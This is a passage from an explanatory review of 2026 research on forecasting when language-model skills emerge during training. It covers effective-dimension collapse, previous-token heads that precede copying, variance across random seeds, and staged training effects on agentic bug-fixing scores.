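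The method estimates where improvement starts but not how good the model will become. Scores are much easier to extrapolate once a model performs above chance. Snell and colleagues cite work by OpenAI that predicted such scores for a model with 1,000 times more compute. The fine-tuning method also requires researchers to name the skill and collect training examples of it. Skills that combine many others, such as those an AI agent needs, may not respond to fine-tuning in the same way.

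### A geometric change that precedes every skill

A precursor is a measurable change inside a model that comes before a skill. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, looked for one in the effective dimension of the internal states,

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the i-th singular value's share of their sum. Two equal singular values give an effective dimension of 2. If one has 90% of the total, the effective dimension is 1.38.

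Billa trained six Transformers with 405,000 to 151 million parameters on eight algorithmic tasks. In every model, the effective dimension fell sharply within the first 1,000 steps and then recovered. The models often learned easy tasks, such as copying, during the fall, and learned addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication later. At medium difficulty, the effective dimension reached its low point before the model learned the task in all 18 combinations of model and hard task.

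The same collapse occurred in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Billa screened seven more benchmarks for a skill that appeared late and chose a logical deduction task. On prompts from this task, the effective dimension in the two larger models was lowest at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000.

| Pythia model | Lowest effective dimension | Accuracy on logical deduction |
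|---|---|---|
| 2.8B | 7.8 | 0% through step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000, 50% at step 143,000 |
| 410M | 6.8 | at most 28% (at step 100,000), then down to 4% |

Billa describes the result for the larger model as a precursor that appears about 49,000 steps before the skill. There was no such gap on seven easier benchmarks, although the effective dimension collapsed on those too.

An event at step 32 isn't much of a forecast of a skill that appears tens of thousands of steps later, because anything that happens that early will come before the skill. The 410-million-parameter model had the same collapse and recovery, but it never became good at logical deduction and later lost most of its gains. Someone who saw both models at step 1,000 would have had little reason to expect such different results. In the algorithmic experiments, Billa's precursor rate excludes the one skill that the smallest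 model never acquired, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

The depth of the collapse distinguished hard tasks from easy ones, but within either group it predicted the order of acquisition no better than chance. All the Pythia results come from finished runs.

### A circuit that forms before copying

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used a more specific precursor, the previous-token head that an induction head relies on. In five Pythia runs with 70 to 410 million parameters, the previous-token score reached 0.37 after 1.07 billion tokens, when the models could barely copy. By the next public checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens, their loss on random text was 9.7 nats lower when the text was repeated than when it first appeared.

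Two OLMo models had previous-token heads at a checkpoint where they could not yet copy well. This is evidence about the order of the two changes, but the checkpoints are too far apart to date either one precisely. For OLMo 2, the checkpoints were at 1 and 21 billion tokens, so copying could have appeared at any point between them. Howe fixed the criteria before measuring the OLMo checkpoints, but the models had already finished training.

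To test forecasts, Howe trained 30 two-layer Transformers on an artificial language, changing only the seed. They learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token score passed 0.10 a median of 975 steps before copying appeared, and the timings of the two events had a correlation of 0.977. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, but typically gave only 50 steps' warning.

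Howe then fixed the forecasting rules before training models with new settings.

| What changed | Predicted time of copying | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Wider model, fewer repetitions in the text | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 10 of 10 |
| New artificial language | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 9 of 10 |
| New learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm | 5 of 5 |

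These are the strongest forecasts from the four methods because Howe made them before the outcomes existed. But Howe is the paper's only author and recorded the rules in the project's own repository, so nobody independent has confirmed them. The models were also tiny, and copying is unusually well understood, whereas researchers don't know the precursors of most other skills.

Howe had to replace the fixed delay with a multiple because halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the delay. The new rule is much less precise. With an alarm at step 5,300, it predicts that copying will begin between steps 5,883 and 7,208, an interval of 1,325 steps. All 30 original runs began copying within 1,750 steps of each other, so this forecast would be only slightly narrower than one based on past runs alone.

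The precursor can also give false alarms. Howe designed a second language in which the previous token helped predict the next one even without repetition, and trained ten models that could not learn to copy. The previous-token score passed the threshold in all ten. A rule that also required a small improvement in copying gave no false alarms, although zero out of ten is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 26%. Natural language is more like this second language, since pairs of words help predict the next word whether or not they recur. A previous-token head alone is therefore weak evidence that an ordinary language model is about to learn to copy.

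### How much the seed matters

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined ten seeds of each Pythia size from 14 to 410 million parameters. They counted a skill as acquired at the first checkpoint where the model's most likely next token was correct on a single prompt. One such prompt required the model to complete a repeated string. At the smaller sizes, some seeds learned to do this at very different times and others never did. All ten seeds succeeded at both 160 and 410 million parameters, and larger models succeeded earlier on average.

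The paper plots these times but doesn't quantify their spread, though the experiments on precursors provide some figures. The slowest of Howe's 30 runs took 31% longer than the fastest. When Billa trained the algorithmic models with three seeds, the times for hard tasks typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps.

Baherwani and colleagues attribute the variation to attention patterns. They found the 16 heads whose patterns mattered most at the first successful checkpoint, then imposed those patterns on the preceding checkpoint. This recovered most of the missing probability of the correct answer. The earlier checkpoint could therefore already use the relevant information, but its attention heads weren't yet attending to the right positions.

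They studied how hard it is to find those places in a task with a known solution. A small Transformer read 16 random bits and had to predict 16 more, each the parity of three particular input bits. There are 560 ways to choose three bits from 16, and knowing two of the right bits does not help predict the parity. The loss on an output bit stayed flat until attention heads settled on the correct inputs, then dropped suddenly.

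Different seeds learned the output bits at different times and in different orders. The bits were equally common and complex, so there was no reason for one to come first. A stable order in language models may likewise depend on large differences between skills, and the order of two similar skills could be random.

Longer contexts made the search harder. In a second task, each output depended on three neighbouring cells of an earlier pattern. With 512 cells in each pattern, no model made progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased attention towards the correct cells, the initial plateau lasted only about 100 steps. Adding attention heads also helped in both tasks, possibly because each head is another chance to find the right attention pattern. This could explain why larger models acquire skills earlier and more reliably.

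Suppose, as a simplification, that a model has the same small chance of finding a pattern at every step and takes 10,000 steps on average. About a tenth of runs will find it by step 1,050, and another tenth will need more than 23,000 steps. No earlier measurement could distinguish the fast runs from the slow ones. Howe's runs were much more regular than this and had a useful precursor, so learning to copy isn't purely random, but the date from one run is still a single sample from a distribution.

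*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) includes a similar warning about its own results, which come from three models of about a billion parameters, each trained once. Training larger models with several seeds is usually too expensive, so forecasters may have to estimate the spread across seeds from smaller models, where it is probably wider.

The seed can also determine how good a model becomes. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* continued training a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model 80 times, each time after resetting its last attention layer and output matrix to different random values. When 10% of the training data came from MMLU, some runs scored close to 0% on the exam because they had not learned the answer format, and others scored 25% or more. With the same mixture, the 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around 25% or above. If half of a model's runs scored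 0% and half scored 30%, an accurate forecast of the average would be 15%, a score that no run achieved. Forecasting the probability of success and the score of a successful run separately would be more useful.

These differences seem to conflict with PolyPythias, which found that most seeds followed the same timetable. Part of the explanation is that a benchmark score averages over many questions, while Baherwani and colleagues' main tests used one prompt per skill. They found that a single run could learn different prompts of the same kind at different times. All ten 410-million-parameter models completed the main copying prompt, but only seven completed every prompt in a larger set. Average scores are therefore probably easier to forecast than individual abilities.

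### Hidden breakthroughs and changes in the data

Kangaslahti and colleagues group text samples by their loss curves. This can reveal breakthroughs that don't show in the total loss, and it doesn't require a list of skills chosen in advance. However, the loss curves must include the change, so the method identifies breakthroughs only after they have happened. Researchers could use it to find an unexpected skill in a small model, then look for precursors of that skill in a larger one.

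Forecasts from early checkpoints also assume that training conditions stay roughly the same. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested checkpoints of a 30-billion-parameter model on fixing real software bugs. Because the checkpoints had not yet had any chat training, each one continued a log of work that another model had started.

| End of training stage | What changed in this stage | Bugs fixed per attempt |
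|---|---|---|
| 2 | higher-quality text, falling learning rate | 10.15% |
| 3 | records of agents at work, context of 32,000 tokens | 27.30% |
| 4 | context of 128,000 tokens | 29.95% |
| 5 | context of 256,000 tokens | 30.65% |

The largest improvement came when the developers added records of agents at work and quadrupled the context length. They made both changes at once, so we can't tell from the results how much each one contributed. Qin and colleagues measured these scores and didn't try to forecast them. Anyone extrapolating from the end of stage 2 would have needed to know what the developers planned to change next.
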